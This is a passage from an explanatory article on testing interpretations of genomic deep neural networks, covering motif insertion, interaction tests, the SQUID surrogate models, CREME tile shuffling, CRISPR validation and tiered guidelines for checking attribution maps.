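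$$\hat I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[f\big(x_n^{\phi}\big) - f(x_n)\Big]$$

where $x_n$ is a random sequence and $x_n^{\phi}$ is the same sequence with the pattern written into it at a fixed position. They compare this to a randomised controlled trial, since nothing about a background influences whether it receives the pattern.

Their test case was ResidualBind, a network that predicts how strongly a protein binds short stretches of RNA (which has the base U where DNA has T). For the protein RBFOX1, they inserted every possible six-letter word at the same place in random sequences. UGCAUG, the protein's known motif, had the largest effect. When they changed the motif one letter at a time, the predicted effects correlated with changes in binding strength measured in earlier laboratory experiments.

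Inserting a whole motif measures its effect on the prediction, which adding up the scores in an attribution map can't reliably do. Suppose a motif raises the prediction by 1, and changing any one of its six letters abolishes the effect. In silico mutagenesis then shows a drop of 1 at each letter. These drops add up to 6, whereas inserting the whole motif gives the correct effect of 1.

Koo and colleagues also found that Gs and Cs near the 3′ end of the RNA raised the predicted binding in nearly all of their 244 datasets. They don't know why, but they note that many steps in the laboratory protocol could have caused it. The datasets cover 207 proteins, which are unlikely to share such a preference, so the effect seems more likely to be an artefact. If so, the experiment correctly shows that the networks rely on something that has no role in binding.

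A weak motif can look unimportant in a sufficiency test and still matter a good deal where it occurs naturally. In *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, Weilert, Brennan and colleagues (2026) trained a ChromBPNet network to predict accessible DNA in mouse embryonic stem cells. They measured the effect of the joint motif of the proteins Oct4 and Sox2, both in random sequences (the sufficiency test) and in its own surroundings. Strong copies of the motif had about 35 percent more effect in their own surroundings than in random sequences, and weak copies had roughly three times as much.

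### Changing two motifs separately and together

Most of the extra effect in that study came from neighbouring motifs. To test whether two motifs interact, one needs four predictions. Suppose a network predicts these levels of accessibility:

| | Without motif B | With motif B |
|---|---|---|
| Without motif A | 10 | 15 |
| With motif A | 20 | 60 |

Alone, A adds 10 to the prediction and B adds 5. If the effects were additive, the prediction for the sequence with both motifs would be 25, so the interaction accounts for the other 35. The table also shows why the necessity and sufficiency tests can disagree. Inserting A where B is absent doubles the prediction, but removing A where B is present cuts it to a quarter.

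Whether A and B interact can depend on the scale. Measured as ratios, A multiplies the prediction by 2 and B by 1.5, so without an interaction the two together would give 30. The actual prediction of 60 is well above that, so they interact on both the additive and ratio scales. If it had been 30, there would have been an interaction of 5 on the additive scale and none on the ratio scale.

Weilert and colleagues ran this test on pairs of motifs throughout the genome. Motifs that open DNA in these cells generally reinforced one another, most strongly when they were less than 70 bases apart.

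### Fitting a simpler model to the network

Testing every combination of changes is impossible for all but very short sequences. A surrogate model gets around this by fitting a simple formula to the network's predictions for a large sample of altered sequences. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, introduced a program for this called SQUID. It typically makes 100,000 copies of a sequence, changes each base with a probability of 10 percent, and records the network's predictions. In the simplest version it then fits

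$$\hat y = g\Big(\theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_{i,\,x_i}\Big)$$

where $\theta_{i,\,x_i}$ is the effect of having base $x_i$ at position $i$, and $g$ is a curve that can flatten out. The effects $\theta$ serve as an attribution map. The curve deals with saturation. For one representative sequence, the surrogate explained 86 percent of the variation in the network's predictions, compared with 58 percent for a similar model without the curve.

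Seitz and colleagues compared the maps with reporter assays of single-base variants at 15 places in the genome that are linked to disease. These are the average correlations for three networks that predict accessible DNA:

| Network | Saliency map | In silico mutagenesis | SQUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Basenji-32 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| ResidualBind-32 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

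SQUID outperforms in silico mutagenesis, even though mutagenesis records exactly how the network responds to each variant. SQUID's surrogate must therefore leave out some of what the network does, apparently mostly noise. This makes SQUID a better guide to the DNA, although it describes the network less exactly than mutagenesis does.

The same ambiguity affects another of SQUID's advantages. When Seitz and colleagues kept training a network long after it had begun to overfit, SQUID's maps changed much less than saliency maps did. This stability is helpful if the changes in the network were noise, but someone who wants to explain the network's predictions may need to know how it changed.

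SQUID can also include a term for every pair of bases. In one sequence with three binding sites for the protein AP-1, some pairs of sites interacted positively and others negatively. When the researchers left out the curve, every pair appeared to interact positively and to about the same degree. The network's response was saturating, so losing a second site mattered less than losing the first. Without the curve, the model fitted this effect as an interaction between particular bases. Pairwise models became hard to fit for sequences longer than about 100 bases. A sequence of that length has 4,950 pairs of positions with nine possible double mutations each, or 44,550 in all.

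### Shuffling whole stretches of the genome

Networks such as Enformer take sequences far too long for this. *Interpreting Cis-Regulatory Interactions from Large-Scale Deep Neural Networks for Genomics* (Toneyan and Koo, 2023) instead divides Enformer's input into tiles of 5,000 bases. Its toolkit, CREME, tests whether a tile is necessary by shuffling the tile's bases and recording the change in a gene's predicted activity. To test whether a tile is sufficient, CREME puts it and the gene's transcription start site into an otherwise shuffled sequence.

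Tiles that raised a gene's activity in their usual surroundings often did little by themselves. To find out how many were needed, Toneyan and Koo found the tile whose shuffling lowered the prediction most, kept it shuffled, and searched for the next. They did this for 152 genes that depended on DNA elsewhere in the input to activate them. On average, five tiles accounted for more than 80 percent of the activity.

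They then compared the results with what they would expect if the effects of single tiles added up. The effects were roughly additive for 65 of the genes. For 59, the tiles were redundant, so shuffling any one of them had little effect while others remained. For the other 28, the tiles depended on each other, so losing one also removed the benefit of its partners. The later version of the study, *Interpreting cis-regulatory interactions from large-scale deep neural networks* (2024), also narrows the search to smaller functional elements within a tile.

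### How an artificial edit can mislead

In all these experiments, the researcher must choose what replaces the original sequence, and the result can depend on that choice. In the GC-content example, overwriting the motif with As and Ts lowered the logit by 0.6, but reordering its letters did not change the logit. Koo and colleagues tried seven kinds of background, including shuffled sequences and real ones with weak or strong binding, and got consistent results. But their RNA sequences were designed to be diverse, and they recommend checking several backgrounds on other data. For a network trained to tell bound DNA from unbound DNA, they suggest using the unbound sequences as backgrounds.

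The replacement may also contain a working motif. *Enhancers display constrained sequence flexibility and context-specific modulation of motif function* reports that hundreds of sequences, of several motif types, could take over the function of an important motif in an enhancer. These were only a small share of all possible sequences, so averaging over several replacements should usually prevent a false negative.

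The edited input may also be unlike the training data, which is a harder problem and affects deletion tests on photographs too. Nagai and colleagues point out that the result can then be misleading because the network generalises poorly, even if the interpretation method is sound. Toneyan and Koo tried to reduce this risk by keeping their edited sequences close to genomic ones, and they treat their findings as hypotheses to test in the laboratory.

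Computing time limits how thorough the tests can be. There are 4,096 possible six-nucleotide sequences, so testing each one at a single position in 1,000 backgrounds takes about 4.1 million predictions per network.

### Making the same change in a cell

Reporter assays can test thousands of altered sequences. Genome editing changes the DNA in its normal place, but at far fewer sites. Nagai and colleagues describe a third option, CRISPR interference, which targets whole regulatory elements in their normal surroundings and can test them one at a time or together.

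An enhancer near the gene *Akr1cl* contains two identical copies of the Sox2 motif, and the Sox2 protein binds both. The network predicted that one copy would contribute much more to accessibility because it lies close to another Sox2 motif and two motifs for the protein Klf4. Weilert and colleagues used CRISPR to introduce point mutations into one copy or the other in living stem cells, then measured the enhancer's accessibility. Mutating the copy far from the other motifs reduced accessibility slightly, while mutating the copy close to them reduced it more than threefold.

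The second copy makes this a much better test than editing the high-scoring site alone. A program that only looks for motifs would rate the two copies equally, so it could not have predicted the difference. The predicted effect sizes were slightly off, but their order was right.

At another enhancer, in the gene *Btbd11*, the researchers edited two motifs separately and together, which gave them all four combinations from the interaction test. Editing both had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, as the network had predicted. These results are strong evidence about the edited sites but weaker evidence about how often the network is right elsewhere, since the researchers didn't pick the two enhancers at random.

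### How rarely researchers check

Such experiments are uncommon. Zhou and colleagues audited attribution methods and found poor agreement between them. They also surveyed 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning in genomics from 2010 to 2025. Just 2.81 percent, or about 100 papers, included laboratory experiments to validate the interpretation. In 86 percent of the papers, the researchers used only one interpretation method. Nearly half relied on judging by eye whether the results made sense, and most reported only one to three successes.

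A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, extracted these data from the papers. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model 98 percent of the time. This is reassuring about the 86 percent figure but not the 2.81 percent, because a random sample of 100 papers would include only about three with laboratory work. If the model had wrongly reported laboratory work in 2 percent of the papers without it, about 70 percent of the papers it counted as having such work would be mistakes. It could also have missed some. The search was also broad, covering proteins as well as DNA and RNA and accepting any abstract with the phrase "attention mechanism", which often just describes a network's design. The survey therefore describes habits across the whole field, not just in work that uses gradient maps.

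Zhou and colleagues answer several defences of these habits. Axioms such as completeness don't guarantee that a method's scores pick out anything biological, although some researchers trust methods that satisfy them. A network can be accurate by using GC content, so accuracy alone doesn't justify trusting its map, as other researchers do. Biologists who inspect maps by eye tend to notice the ones that fit their expectations, and may accept a highlight that lies beside the binding site. General benchmarks of attribution methods mostly use images or tables, which lack features of DNA such as combinations of motifs and long-distance interactions.

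They also argue that laboratory work can't be the main check, because a study can validate only a handful of predictions and researchers tend to choose the most promising. But reporter assays can test many more, such as the one that Salomon and colleagues ran on tens of thousands of variants. The objection about numbers is fairer for genome editing, and the bias in choosing targets affects both methods.

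### What each level of checking can support

Zhou and colleagues propose guidelines in three tiers, divided by how much work they take. Under the first tier, which Zhou and colleagues consider mandatory, researchers should apply at least three interpretation methods of different kinds, compare the maps with random scores and with maps of shuffled sequences, choose their measures of success in advance, and report results for the whole test set.

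These steps guard against chance and selective reporting, but they don't establish any of the three claims. A gradient map measures local sensitivity without them. Agreement between maps doesn't prove reliance, because methods can share an error. In BlockMNIST, for example, several methods highlighted the empty block. Maps can also be right when they disagree. Zhou and colleagues advise researchers to stop if the methods strongly disagree, but a researcher who followed this advice strictly might have given up on maps that worked, since all five methods in their own audit located the binding sites of CTCF fairly well despite poor agreement.

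The second tier is further experiments on the network. Researchers run a deletion test, then keep only the highest-scoring positions and check whether the network still makes the same prediction. They compare both results with results for random positions, and repeat the tests for confident and uncertain predictions, for GC-rich and AT-rich sequences, and for different kinds of regulatory element. These tests can support the claim that the network relies on the highlighted positions, although the evidence is limited because the edits are artificial. Inserting and removing particular motifs gives more specific evidence of the same kind, but none of these experiments shows that the positions matter in the cell.

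Only the third tier, laboratory experiments, can support that claim. Zhou and colleagues ask researchers to draw their targets at random from the whole range of scores, including known functional sites that the map scored low, register the targets before the experiment, and report every result. Researchers need the low-scoring targets to measure how well a high score predicts an effect and how many working sites the map misses. Suppose a map gives high scores to 1,000 sites and low scores to 9,000, and researchers edit 20 sites drawn at random from each group. If 12 of the high-scoring edits and 2 of the low-scoring ones change the gene's activity, edits to high-scoring sites are about six times as likely to have an effect. But extrapolating to all 10,000 sites gives roughly 600 working sites in the high-scoring group and 900 in the low-scoring one, so the map would have missed more than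 half of them.
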